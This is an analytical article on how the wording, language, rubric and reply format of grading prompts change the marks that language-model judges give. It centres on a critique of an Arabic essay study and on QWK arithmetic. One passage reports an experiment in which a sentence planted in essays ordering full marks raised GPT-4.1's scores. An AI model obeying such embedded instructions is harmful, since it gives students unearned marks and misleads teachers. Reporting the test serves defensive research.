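# How prompt language, rubrics and reply format change the grades that language models give

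## What a grading prompt contains and how grades are judged

Automated grading with language models means asking a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Gemini, to mark a student's answer. Researchers have tried to score essays by computer since the 1960s, but most earlier programs had to learn from many scripts that people had already marked. A language model needs only directions in ordinary words. The grading prompt is the whole text sent to the model for one grading, including the directions and the answer, and a model used this way is a judge model. People use judge models to mark school and university work and to score other language models' writing, a practice researchers call LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). In both uses, rewording the directions can change the mark even if the answer stays the same.

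Suppose a Spanish-speaking pupil has to explain why ice floats on water, and writes "Porque el hielo pesa menos que el agua" (because ice weighs less than water). The pupil is half right. Ice floats because it is less dense, so that a given volume of ice weighs less than the same volume of water. One teacher sends the question and the answer to a model with this request:

> Califica la respuesta de 0 a 2. Escribe solo la nota.

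In English: grade the answer from 0 to 2, write only the mark. A colleague sends the same question and answer with another request:

> Grade the answer from 0 to 2. Give your reasons briefly, then the mark.

Both teachers want the same judgement of the same pupil's sentence, on the same scale. If one gets a 1 and the other a 2, the difference comes from the wording of their prompts or from randomness in how the model produces text.

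### The parts of the prompt

| Part | In the ice example | Language it may be in |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Grade the answer | Any; often English |
| Question | Why does ice float on water? | The student's, or a translation |
| Rubric | 2 for lower density, 1 for "lighter" alone | The examiners' original wording, or a translation |
| Standard answer | Ice is less dense than liquid water | The student's, or a translation |
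| Scale | 0 to 2 | Digits need no translation; level names such as "fair" do |
| Answer to be graded | The pupil's sentence | Normally the original |
| Reply format | The mark alone, or reasons and then the mark | Usually that of the instructions; the reasons may come in another |

A rubric states the criteria for a grade, often with a description of each score level, and a standard answer is a reference solution for comparison. Neither teacher supplied one. Some prompts, called few-shot prompts, also include graded examples, which are sample answers with their correct scores. A prompt without graded examples is called zero-shot.

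The parts of a grading prompt can be in different languages. A monolingual prompt uses one language throughout, either the student's own or English with everything translated. A bilingual prompt combines instructions in one language with content in another. Ghazawi and Simpson (2025) used a bilingual prompt in *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* for a university question on the definition of environmental chemistry. The task, the reply format and a scale from 0 ("very poor") to 5 ("excellent") were in English. The question, the standard answer and three criteria worth 2, 2 and 1 marks were in Arabic.

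Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, mixed languages even within sentences. Their instructions were in English, while the rubric, the students' task and the essays were in Estonian. They kept the Estonian word *kirjand* in the English instructions, since "essay" may not convey the particular school genre, and told the model to give its reasons in Estonian keywords.

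The prompt also contains the answer being graded, so the model may follow instructions written in the answer, a risk that human markers do not face. Karjus and colleagues added to each of 100 essays a sentence that ordered the grader to award full marks. GPT-4.1's scores rose by an average of 6.43 points out of 27, and every essay gained at least 2 points.

### Which changes should leave the grade alone

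Translating or paraphrasing the instructions doesn't change the criteria, and neither does asking for a bare number instead of a number with reasons. A pupil could fairly complain if any of these changes moved the mark. But if the teacher adds that 2 marks require the word "density", an answer that used to earn 2 may now rightly earn 1, because the teacher has changed the criteria. A rubric can spell out what a competent marker would have looked for anyway, or it can add a new requirement. When marks move after someone adds a rubric, the change alone isn't enough to tell which of the two happened.

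In test theory, parallel forms are two versions of a test that should measure the same thing. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which deals with language models in psychological research, treats score changes caused by surface wording as failures of parallel-forms reliability. It cites work in which trivial edits, such as relabeling options or reordering definitions, could change a model's answers more than 70% of the time. These examples come from psychology, so the figure is not an estimate for grading.

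Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, expect scores to stay stable under fewer kinds of prompt change. They think typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms should not affect scores, but they regard a fully reworded or reordered prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own check. By that reasoning, a translated prompt would also be a new instrument. The two positions are compatible in practice, because a teacher may reasonably want the Spanish and English requests to yield the same mark and still have to test whether they do.

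### Consistency, validity and severity

Consistency is how far the same answer gets the same score across repeated runs of one prompt or across equivalent prompts. Much of the literature calls this reliability. Validity is how far scores measure the quality they are meant to measure. The joint standards of the American testing profession, quoted in Shepard (2016), tie validity to how scores are interpreted and used, so marks that rank a class well may still be unfit for deciding who passes. Most grading experiments measure only agreement with expert markers, which is narrower than validity. Severity is a judge's tendency to mark higher or lower than people do on average.

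The invented marks below show why these need separate measurement. A human expert and two judge models have marked ten answers from 0 to 5, and each model gives the same ten marks every time the prompt runs.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Judge A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
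| Judge B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Both judges are perfectly consistent. Judge A gives every answer one point too many. Judge B's average mark is right, but it puts several answers in the wrong order.

A model can give nearly the same grades every time and still grade inaccurately. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 responses from a still smaller one, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. One judge, LLaMA-3-8B, gave the identical score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, but its scores correlated with the average of nine human raters at only 0.275 and ran 23 points too high. The raters agreed closely with one another (their average correlation was 0.967), so disagreement among them is unlikely to explain the gap. Results from models this small are weak evidence of how well the best current judges grade.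 *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) notes that the opposite can also happen, with a model agreeing with people on average but giving different grades from run to run.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

The usual measure of agreement in essay scoring is quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance alone would produce, and it can fall below 0. Large disagreements cost more than small ones:

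QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of answers to which the human gave mark i and the judge gave mark j, and N is the number of possible marks. Eᵢⱼ is the number of such answers expected if the two sets of marks were independent. It equals the number of times the human gave i multiplied by the number of times the judge gave j, divided by the total number of answers.

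For Judge A, N is 6, so a one-point difference has a weight of 1/25. The judge and the human differ by one point on all ten answers, so the top sum is 10 × 1/25 = 0.4. The human gave each mark from 0 to 4 twice, and the judge gave each mark from 1 to 5 twice, so each of the 25 possible pairs has an expected count of 2 × 2 / 10 = 0.4. The weighted sum of these counts is 2.0, so QWK is 1 − 0.4/2.0 = 0.80.

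The division by ten is easy to leave out. *DSBench* (2024), a set of test tasks for data-analysis programs, includes it by requiring that expected and observed counts have the same sum. The formula that Ghazawi and Simpson print omits it and uses the raw products. With that formula, Judge A would score 0.98, and with 307 essays, the size of their full test set, even random marks would score above 0.99. Their reported values go down almost to zero, which the printed formula could not produce, so the error is very probably in the printed formula and not in their calculations.

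Judge B also scores 0.80: eight one-point errors make the top sum 0.32, and the bottom sum is 1.6. An approximation in Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, makes clear how two such different judges can tie:

QWK ≈ r × 2sₕsⱼ / (sₕ² + sⱼ² + (mₕ − mⱼ)²)

In this formula, r is the correlation between the two sets of marks, s is a standard deviation and m is a mean, with h for the human and j for the judge. Judge A has a perfect correlation but loses a fifth of its score because its mean differs from the human's. Judge B has the same mean as the human and a correlation of 0.80. A teacher could correct Judge A by subtracting one point from every mark, but no such adjustment would help Judge B.

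Both judges would meet the common acceptance rule of 0.70 for automated scores, which Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena cite in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*. If the pass mark is 3, the human passes four students and Judge A passes six, as if the pass mark had been lowered to 2. Judge B also passes four, but it passes one student who should have failed and fails one who should have passed. QWK is calculated without a pass mark, so it can't show these differences.

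QWK also depends on how widely the marks are spread. If the human had given only 2s and 3s, in equal numbers, Judge A's extra point would have lowered QWK to 0.33. Doewes and colleagues show the same effect with three answers. Two raters who swap a 1 and a 2 and agree on a 3 reach 0.50, but if they agree on a 4 instead, they reach 0.78. In their experiments on real essays, one scoring program's QWK rose from 0.66 to 0.74, crossing the acceptance line, when they added the two human marks instead of averaging them. Albatarni and Elsayed report in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* that QWK can be unstable or misleading under certain dataset sizes, score ranges and uneven distributions of marks.

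Other measures have to be reported alongside it. The professional standards that *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) follows add the share of exactly equal marks and the difference between the means in standard deviations. Judge A does badly on both, with no equal marks and a gap of 0.71 standard deviations. Rank correlation would miss these faults because Judge A orders the answers perfectly. Matching averages can be just as misleading. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) imagine five essays worth 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 and a marker who awards those same marks in reverse order. The marker's mean and spread are exactly right, but the ranking is reversed.

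### Human markers as the yardstick

How high a QWK should be depends on how well people agree on the same scripts. According to Uto, two human markers reach 0.75 on average on ASAP, a widely used collection of English school essays, and 0.50 on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English. A QWK of 0.60 would therefore be disappointing for a judge model on ASAP but respectable on ELLIPSE. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* summarises a review of 49 studies, which found values from 0.45 to 0.99. These values are hard to interpret without the human figure for each task.

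Agreement between two markers is a natural standard for a judge, but Uto shows that a judge can exceed it. Researchers usually compare the judge with the average of two markers, which contains less error than one person's marks. If two markers' scores correlate at 0.50 and each mark is a true score plus random error, half the variation in each marker's scores is error. Averaging halves that error, so two thirds of the variation in the average comes from the true scores. A perfect judge would then correlate with the average at √(2/3), or 0.82, and a judge as error-prone as one marker would correlate with it at √(1/2 × 2/3), or 0.58. A judge that correlates with the average at 0.55 therefore exceeds the 0.50 between markers but is still slightly worse than a single marker.

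The calculation assumes that markers err independently. If they share a bias, such as favoring long essays, averaging their grades won't remove it, and a judge with the same bias will seem more accurate because of it. Agreement with experts is good but incomplete evidence of validity.

### The Estonian school-leaving essays

The human grades that models are compared with are themselves somewhat inconsistent. In Estonia's national essay exam, two experts mark each upper-secondary essay without seeing each other's scores, and a third steps in if the scores differ by more than 30%. Karjus and colleagues report that this happened with 5.5% of 7,220 essays in 2023 and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024. Of the 96 students who appealed in 2024, 60% got a higher mark.

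The researchers obtained 781 year 9 essays and 764 year 12 essays from the 2024 trial of a digital exam, each with two human marks. The official rubric has nine categories, each worth 0 to 3 points, for a maximum of 27. They sent each essay to the model nine times, with one category in each prompt, and the model gave short reasons before each score.

| Model and year | Average difference from human mean (points of 27) | Average error (points) | Totals within human range |
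|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, year 9 | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| o4-mini, year 9 | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| GPT-4.1, year 9 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, year 9 | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| Gemini 2 Flash, year 12 | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| GPT-4.1, year 12 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |

o4-mini had no severity at all on average and still missed the typical total by more than two and a half points, because its errors in the two directions cancelled out. GPT-4.1 was mildly generous with the younger students and very generous with the older ones, so severity belongs to a model on a particular task and not to the model alone. A version of the year 12 prompt with stronger warnings against leniency lowered its excess only from 4.68 to 4.27 points.

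Between 32% and 64% of the totals fell outside the range of human scores, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the models always stayed within it. The range was also broad, because the researchers set its ends by adding up the lower human mark in every category and then the higher one. The figures do support their weaker claim that most of the models scored within the range more often than not. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the study did not compare English with Estonian instructions.

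No student's result depended on the model's grading. The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Karjus and colleagues propose using a model as one of two markers, with a person making the final decision. Yeadon and colleagues note that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, does not allow AI to be the sole marker.

### Student work and model outputs

Much of the research on judge models concerns text written by other models, and usually aims to find out which system is better. Errors on single answers may average out over hundreds of answers in such comparisons, but an error on a student's only script can decide whether they pass. Model-written texts also differ from student texts. Karjus and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 20 exam essays and then grade them with the stricter prompt; 19 received all 27 points, while the real year 12 students averaged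 18.2. When nearly every text gets the top mark, the grades vary too little to show much effect from a change of prompt. A model may also favour its own writing when grading.

Human checks are often more limited too. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, warns that results vary with the prompt's language and that researchers tend to trust the judges too much. A dataset's name also does not always show what kind of evidence it offers. In the study by Yeadon and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the physics exam answers, but the essays came from a separate pool.

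*BenGER* (2026), a study of German law exams, used the same judge and rubric to mark solutions written by people and by language models. The judge's scores correlated with those of human reviewers at 0.76 on the human solutions and 0.64 on the model solutions. The share of reviewers whom the judge could replace without loss fell from 0.60 on the human solutions to zero on the model solutions. These numbers are rough because they come from only five reviewers and 45 solutions, but all six judge models showed the fall. It is therefore risky to assume that a prompt effect measured on model outputs will be the same size, or appear at all, on student scripts.

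## The Arabic essay experiment that varied language, rubric and reply format

In January 2025 Ghazawi and Simpson reported that GPT-4 Turbo marked Arabic exam answers better with English instructions and Arabic content than with everything in English, a gain they put at 49.49%. Their trials varied the language, the supporting material and the reply format on real student work. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4 Turbo, so the scores are no guide to how well models grade Arabic now. But we can still partly work out from the published numbers how much of the gain came from the language of the prompt.

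### The essays and the questions

The answers come from AR-AES, a collection that Ghazawi and Simpson described in *Automated Essay Scoring in Arabic* (2024). It contains 2,046 essays that undergraduates at Umm Al-Qura University in Saudi Arabia wrote in midterm exams for four courses, with three questions in each course. Some are very short, and the shortest has only two tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Every question has marking criteria and a standard answer. The course director marked each essay first, then a colleague from the same faculty marked it. Ghazawi and Simpson treat the director's marks as correct, so each QWK below measures agreement with one person.

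For the prompt trials, the researchers chose three of the 12 questions at random: one narrative, one source-dependent (answerable from the course material) and one argumentative.

| Question | Task | What earns the 5 marks | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, narrative | Explain the difference between data and information, with examples | Defining data (1) and information (1), drawing the distinction (2), relevant examples (1) | 279 |
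| 9, source-dependent | Give the scientific definition of environmental chemistry | The definition (2), the aspects it covers (2), its importance (1) | 116 |
| 11, argumentative | Discuss whether eating genetically modified fruit is healthy | What the fruit consists of, its benefits and drawbacks, reasons that make it acceptable | 106 |

Question 9 has a short answer that students could memorise. Question 11 appears open-ended, but its criteria reserve a mark for reasons in favour of the fruit, which a judge model can't infer without the rubric.

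### The prompts and their scores

The first prompt was a single line of Arabic telling the model to mark the essay out of 5. GPT-4 sometimes added unrequested feedback and sometimes marked out of 100, so Ghazawi and Simpson recorded no comparable result. They then listed the six allowed marks, banned explanations, switched to English and added supporting material. GPT-4's agreement with the course director, measured in QWK, was as follows.

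| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 9 | Question 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, six allowed marks | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Arabic, six allowed marks, "only the final mark" | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| The same in English | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| All English, with rubric and standard answer | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| English instructions, Arabic content, with rubric and standard answer | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
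| All English, with graded examples as well | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| English instructions, Arabic content, with graded examples as well | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

The first two rows differ only in the reply format. Forbidding explanations was associated with gains of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.02, which may come more from how replies were converted into marks than from better marking. Under the looser prompt, GPT-4 occasionally gave a range of scores, and Ghazawi and Simpson do not explain how they turned a range into a mark. Even under the stricter prompt, some replies put the number in a phrase such as "The final grade is: 3 out of 5", and the researchers extracted it with a text-matching rule.

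Putting the short prompt into English added 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. Differences this small on a few dozen essays are not evidence of an effect, though Ghazawi and Simpson call them a noticeable increase of about 6%. The row may still be the most informative in the table. They describe these trials as combining Arabic text with English prompts, which suggests that the essays stayed in Arabic. If so, the third row is already a bilingual prompt and differs from the second only in the language of the instructions, which made almost no difference.

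The large gains are two rows further down, where the prompt includes a rubric and standard answer. There, switching from an all-English prompt to English instructions with Arabic content raised the score by 0.25 on question 9 and 0.28 on question 11, but did not change it on question 1.

### Where the 49.49% comes from

The headline figure is the average of three percentages, one for each question:

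- question 1: 0.24 / 0.24 − 1 = 0%
- question 9: 0.66 / 0.41 − 1 = 61.0%
- question 11: 0.60 / 0.32 − 1 = 87.5%

Their mean is 49.49%, although none of the three questions improved by close to half. The percentages also look large because the starting scores were low. A rise of 0.28 from 0.32 is an 87.5% increase, while the same rise from 0.60 would be 47%. The average QWK rose by 0.18, from 0.32 to 0.50.

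The same calculation for the two prompts with graded examples gives gains of 4.2%, 32.1% and 4.9%. The average is about 14%, or 0.07 in QWK, and nearly all of it comes from question 9. These prompts contained three sample answers for each of the six marks, 18 in all. The examples may have supplied, in English, most of what the all-English prompt had lacked on question 11, where its score rose from 0.32 to 0.61. A user who includes graded examples should not expect a 50% gain from leaving the content in Arabic.

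Ghazawi and Simpson describe the 49.49% as a gain over prompts "solely in Arabic or English", but they calculated it against the English prompt only. They could not have calculated the equivalent for Arabic, because they never gave GPT-4 an Arabic prompt with the rubric and standard answer.

### Which changes came together

The GPT-4 trials fill only some of the possible combinations.

| Language | Short prompt | With rubric and standard answer | With graded examples as well |
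|---|---|---|---|
| All Arabic | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| English instructions, Arabic content | Probably tested | Tested | Tested |
| All English | Probably not tested | Tested | Tested |

The empty cell in the middle of the top row, for an all-Arabic prompt with a rubric and standard answer, matters most. If that prompt had scored 0.66 on question 9, the English instructions would have contributed nothing, and teachers would be advised to keep everything in the students' language. Mixing the languages would look valuable if it had scored 0.40.

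Ghazawi and Simpson attribute the bilingual prompt's better results to the clarity of English instructions. But the all-English prompt had English instructions too, so clarity alone can't explain why it did worse. The two prompts differed in the language of the question, the rubric, the standard answer and, it appears, the essays themselves. Ghazawi and Simpson write that the bilingual prompt avoided translating the students' answers, which implies that the all-English prompt did use translations. The graded examples in the all-English prompt are in English, and the sample answer worth 0 marks begins "Are the interactions resulting in the environment due to". An examiner cannot easily tell whether the confusion in that sentence came from the student or the translation. The gap between the two prompts may therefore come entirely from the harm done by translation, rather than from any benefit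 of mixing languages.

The effect of the rubric is just as hard to isolate, because several things changed at once. The long English prompt added the rubric, the standard answer, verbal labels on the scale and the exam question, which the short prompts did not include as printed. Scores rose by 0.01, 0.11 and 0.04 between the short English prompt and the long one. If the essays also changed language at this point, translation could have hidden part of the benefit of the added material.

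Descriptions of the winning prompt are also inconsistent about which parts were in English. Ghazawi and Simpson list the evaluation criteria among the English parts and the rubrics among the Arabic ones, though these are the same thing. Ghazawi's doctoral thesis, *Automatic Essay Scoring in Arabic* (September 2025), describes the strategy as combining Arabic essays with English scoring guidelines. In the printed prompts, only the heading above the criteria is in English. A teacher who followed the thesis's wording and translated the rubric into English would be using a combination that isn't in the table.

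### How many essays GPT-4 marked

Ghazawi and Simpson do not state how many essays each score in the prompt trials is based on. The collection has 279, 116 and 106 answers to the three questions, but they set aside 15% of the essays for testing, which comes to 42, 17 and 16.

The smaller numbers are very probably right. The two bilingual rows reappear unchanged among the main results, next to models trained on the remaining essays. The study's other figures also fit the smaller numbers. In environmental chemistry, 76.92% of GPT-4's marks were within one mark of the director's without graded examples, and 90.38% were with them. These percentages equal 40 and 47 out of 52, the size of that course's test split, and no whole number of essays out of the course's full 348 gives either one. The biotechnology figures match its test split of 48 in the same way. For the other two courses, the percentages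 fit 122 and 69 essays but cannot come from the full test splits of 126 and 81, so a few answers may have been left out, perhaps because the reply contained no usable mark.

With 17 essays, a couple of marks can change QWK a lot. If the director's and the model's marks have the same mean and a standard deviation of 1.5, one error of three marks lowers QWK by about 9 / (17 × 4.5), or 0.12. Two such errors would account for nearly all of the difference between 0.41 and 0.66 on question 9.

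The study gives no confidence intervals for its scores, but treating QWK as an ordinary correlation gives rough ones. With 17 essays, the 95% interval would run from −0.09 to 0.74 for the lower score and from 0.26 to 0.87 for the higher one. With all 116 essays, the intervals would be 0.25 to 0.55 and 0.54 to 0.75, and the difference would be fairly convincing. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real effect, because GPT-4 marked the same essays under both prompts. Comparing the results essay by essay would be more precise, but would require the individual marks. Albatarni and Elsayed recommend variants of Gwet's AC2, another agreement measure, as more reliable than QWK.

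Ghazawi and Simpson picked the bilingual prompt because it scored best on these questions and then reported the same scores as results, so some of its lead may be luck. They also report only one score per prompt, with no repeated runs, which leaves its advantage uncertain. The trials therefore measure agreement with the director but not consistency.

Adding graded examples to the bilingual prompt raised the score on all three trial questions (1, 9 and 11). But when Ghazawi and Simpson ran both versions on all 12 questions, the examples raised the score on five and lowered it on seven, and the average fell from 0.56 to 0.54. Some scores changed a lot, rising from 0.61 to 0.93 on question 8 and falling from 0.31 to 0.09 on question 6. With all the questions pooled, however, examples raised the score from 0.45 to 0.64. Results from the three trial questions can therefore mislead, and English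 and bilingual prompts were compared only on those three.

### The fine-tuned Llama 2

Only one comparison in the study covers all three language arrangements, and it uses a different kind of model. Ghazawi and Simpson fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, by training it further on essays paired with instructions and the director's marks. On the whole dataset, the model scored 0.27 with all-Arabic prompts, 0.46 with all-English prompts, and 0.51 with English instructions and Arabic content.

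The bilingual prompt ranked first again, and the ranking is more reliable here because the test split has 307 essays. Unlike in the GPT-4 results, the bilingual prompt beat the all-English one by only 0.05, and the all-Arabic prompt scored far below the rest. This could support using English instructions, since the GPT-4 trials didn't include an all-Arabic prompt.

The training may have favored the bilingual prompt, though. The sample training item that Ghazawi and Simpson print has English instructions around an Arabic question, rubric and standard answer, and they describe building the training data first and varying the prompts afterwards. If they trained the model only on items of that kind, the bilingual prompt matched the training format, and the all-Arabic score partly reflects a change of format after training. A teacher using a ready-made model would not have this mismatch.

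The model was also a weak marker. When Ghazawi and Simpson trained and tested it on one course at a time, its QWK was between 0.02 and 0.09. In management information systems, 90.9% of its marks were within one mark of the director's, yet its QWK was 0.02, as would happen if it gave almost every student the same mark. It is also unclear which model this was, because the model trained on instructions is the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in one passage and the smaller OpenLLaMA in another. I would not assume that its language ranking holds for GPT-4, let alone for current models.

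### Human markers and AraBERT

Agreement between the two human markers was 0.52, 0.90 and 0.78 on questions 1, 9 and 11. GPT-4's agreement with its best prompt was lower on all three, at 0.25, 0.74 and 0.64. Ghazawi and Simpson write that language models surpassed human agreement on 8 of the 12 questions, but they count the best of four set-ups on each question, two of them fine-tuned. With the bilingual prompt and no graded examples, GPT-4 exceeded human agreement only on question 3 (0.75 against 0.68) and matched it on question 4.

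On Question 1, GPT-4's QWK stayed between 0.18 and 0.25 across seven prompts, whatever the language or the supporting material. This might be partly because GPT-4 marked more strictly than the director. In 2024 Ghazawi and Simpson reported that the second marker gave the same mark as the director on only 23% of these answers and a lower one on 52%, so the director was generous compared with a colleague. A model as strict as the second marker would also lose QWK. But the graded examples, which showed GPT-4 the director's own marks, changed its QWK by only 0.01. Without GPT-4's average mark or its correlation with the director's marks, nobody can tell whether it was too strict or put the answers in the wrong order.

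A much smaller model could predict the director's marks. AraBERT, an Arabic language model with 370 million parameters, scored 0.88 on the whole dataset after training on 1,432 marked essays. Ghazawi and Simpson also trained a separate copy for each question. On the three trial questions, these copies scored 0.89, 0.98 and 0.84 after training on only about 195, 81 and 74 marked essays. AraBERT's lead over the second marker on question 1 probably reflects this training, which taught it what this director rewards. This makes the comparison with GPT-4 uneven, since a teacher writing a prompt may have no marked essays.

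### Attempts to repeat the result

No published study appears to have repeated the language comparison on these essays with a newer model. Ghazawi and Simpson published their work in *Computers and Education: Artificial Intelligence* in December 2025, and Ghazawi restates the bilingual finding in the thesis, but neither is an independent test. Al Mandhari, Pham Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompting for Arabic Essay Proficiency*, tried eight models on 195 other Arabic essays, but they wrote all their prompts in Arabic, so their results cannot test the bilingual finding. They calculated intervals for QWK, and several were wide even with more than ten times as many essays as the test split for question 9. Najjar and Syed (2026), in *Large Language Models for Arabic Automated Essay Scoring*, reviewed 30 studies and list reproducibility among the field's continuing problems.

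## Instructions in one language or two

The 49.49% gain that Ghazawi and Simpson reported came from comparing two prompts with English instructions, so it is weak evidence about which language a teacher should write instructions in. To test that, researchers have to change the language of the instructions and keep the answers the same. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 did so, mostly with texts by language models or professional writers instead of students, and their results conflict.

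### Four ways to arrange the languages

A teacher with Spanish answers to mark can arrange the prompt in four ways.

| Arrangement | Instructions, scale and reply format | Rubric | Question and standard answer | Pupil's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the student's language | Spanish | Spanish | Spanish | Spanish |
| English instructions, original content | English | Spanish | Spanish | Spanish |
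| English instructions and rubric | English | English | Spanish | Spanish |
| Everything in English | English | English | English | English translation |

The cleanest test compares an all-Spanish prompt with a version in which only the instructions are in English. If the rubric is in English too, a change in marks could also come from a slight change in a criterion's meaning during translation. Translating the pupil's answer as well changes the text that the model grades. If the translator rendered "pesa menos" (weighs less) as "is less dense", the pupil would get a mark for a term they hadn't used.

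Researchers use conflicting names for these arrangements. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, call a prompt "Monolingual" if it is wholly in the language of the content, and "Cross-Lingual" if the instructions and rubric are in English. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, use the same two terms for the languages in which they trained a judge, and their "full translation" is into Basque or Spanish. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, contrast English prompts with target-language prompts, but by "prompt" they mean only the instructions and the rubric. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, kept the instructions in English throughout, and Vieira, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *ALBA*, compared English with European Portuguese.

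| Study | Its own term | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Ghazawi and Simpson | Mixed-language | English instructions, original content |
| Fu and Liu | English prompt | English instructions and rubric |
| Zubiaga and colleagues | Full translation | All in the content's language |
| Zubiaga and colleagues | Partial translation | English instructions and rubric; the standard answer apparently in English too |
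| Anugraha and colleagues | English prompt | English instructions and rubric |
| Anugraha and colleagues | Target prompt | All in the content's language |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | Zero-Shot; Cross-Lingual | English instructions and rubric |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | Monolingual | All in the content's language |
| Vieira and colleagues | pt-PT prompt | All in the content's language |
| Vieira and colleagues | EN prompt | English instructions and, it seems, rubric |

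Of these studies, only Ghazawi and Simpson's tested English instructions with a rubric in the students' language, the prompt that did best in the Arabic trials. The others changed the language of the instructions and rubric together, so they can neither confirm nor refute that prompt's advantage.

### The language of the answers

A judge may grade the same answer differently in Spanish and in Telugu even if the instructions stay the same. Fu and Liu tested this with five judge models and 25 languages, on questions about a passage, school mathematics, translation, summarisation and dialogue. The instructions were in English and named the language of the content, which had the same meaning in every language. Every answer was the correct one from the dataset, so a perfect judge would have marked them all correct or given them all 5 out of 5.

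Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which treats the judge's verdicts in each language as if they came from a separate rater:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is how often the judge gives the same answer the same verdict in two languages, and Pₑ is how often it would do so by chance, given how frequently it uses each verdict. Fu and Liu give an average of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. The 25 combinations of judge and task in their main results average less, at 0.24 for verdicts of correct or incorrect and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

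These numbers make the judges look less consistent than they were. Aya Expanse called 96.9% of the answers about passages correct, and its kappa was 0.30. With so many identical verdicts, chance alone would produce 93.9% agreement. Solving the formula for P shows that two languages got the same verdict 95.7% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, on summaries, but it called only 65.6% of them correct, and the same calculation gives 79% agreement. GPT-4o therefore changed its verdict between languages almost five times as often as Aya Expanse, even though its kappa was higher. Mehrabi and colleagues saw the same problem in their data, where kappa fell towards zero despite substantial raw agreement.

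Even so, a judge that reverses its verdict on a fifth of comparisons is inconsistent across languages. Verdicts in German and Spanish were closer to the English ones than verdicts in languages with little training data were. On mathematics, one judge's verdicts in Telugu and English agreed almost exactly as often as expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.002. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya Expanse, a model trained specifically for multilingual use. Fu and Liu suggest letting three open models vote. The vote was usually more consistent than the worst of the three, but with grades from 1 to 5 it was less consistent than the best of them on all five tasks.

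More recent judges also do better in some languages than in others. Zubiaga and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score 2,000 model answers from FLASK, a collection with human scores, with instructions and rubrics in English for every language. Its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.684 in English, 0.577 in Spanish and 0.606 in Basque. People scored the English originals, while the Spanish and Basque texts are machine translations, so translation errors may explain part of the drop.

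Judges can agree more often in a language with less training data. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what models know about early reading instruction, pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 97.5% to 98.7% of short answers in Kiswahili and 92.8% to 96.4% in English. These figures measure only agreement between judges, and two judges can agree while both are harsher in one language.

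Teachers cannot avoid the problem simply by translating the content. *CulturALL* (2026) tested models on practical questions rooted in local cultures, and accuracy fell by 8.08 points to 36.40% when the prompts were translated into English. The paper suggests that translation may have removed cultural context. The models were answering questions, not grading, but a judge that has to work out the right answer itself could lose the same information.

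### English instructions for Basque and Spanish answers

Zubiaga and colleagues make the most direct recommendation to write instructions in English. Each item in their data has a task, an answer, a rubric, a standard answer and a score from 1 to 5. They made one version of the data entirely in Basque or Spanish and another in which only the task and the answer were in those languages. They fine-tuned three open models with 8 billion parameters and tested them on RECON, a set of 500 items.

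Models trained with English instructions reached a correlation of 0.73 with the reference scores, against 0.56 for models trained with instructions translated into Basque or Spanish. Both groups received English instructions in the test, so part of the gap may come from the second group's change of language rather than from a benefit of prompting in English. A similar doubt applies to the fine-tuned Llama 2 in the Arabic study. Zubiaga and colleagues also conclude that English instructions at test time were better whichever version a model had trained on, but for RECON they show this only in a plot.

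They do give numbers for FLASK, where people set the scores. The table shows the mean squared error, for which lower is better.

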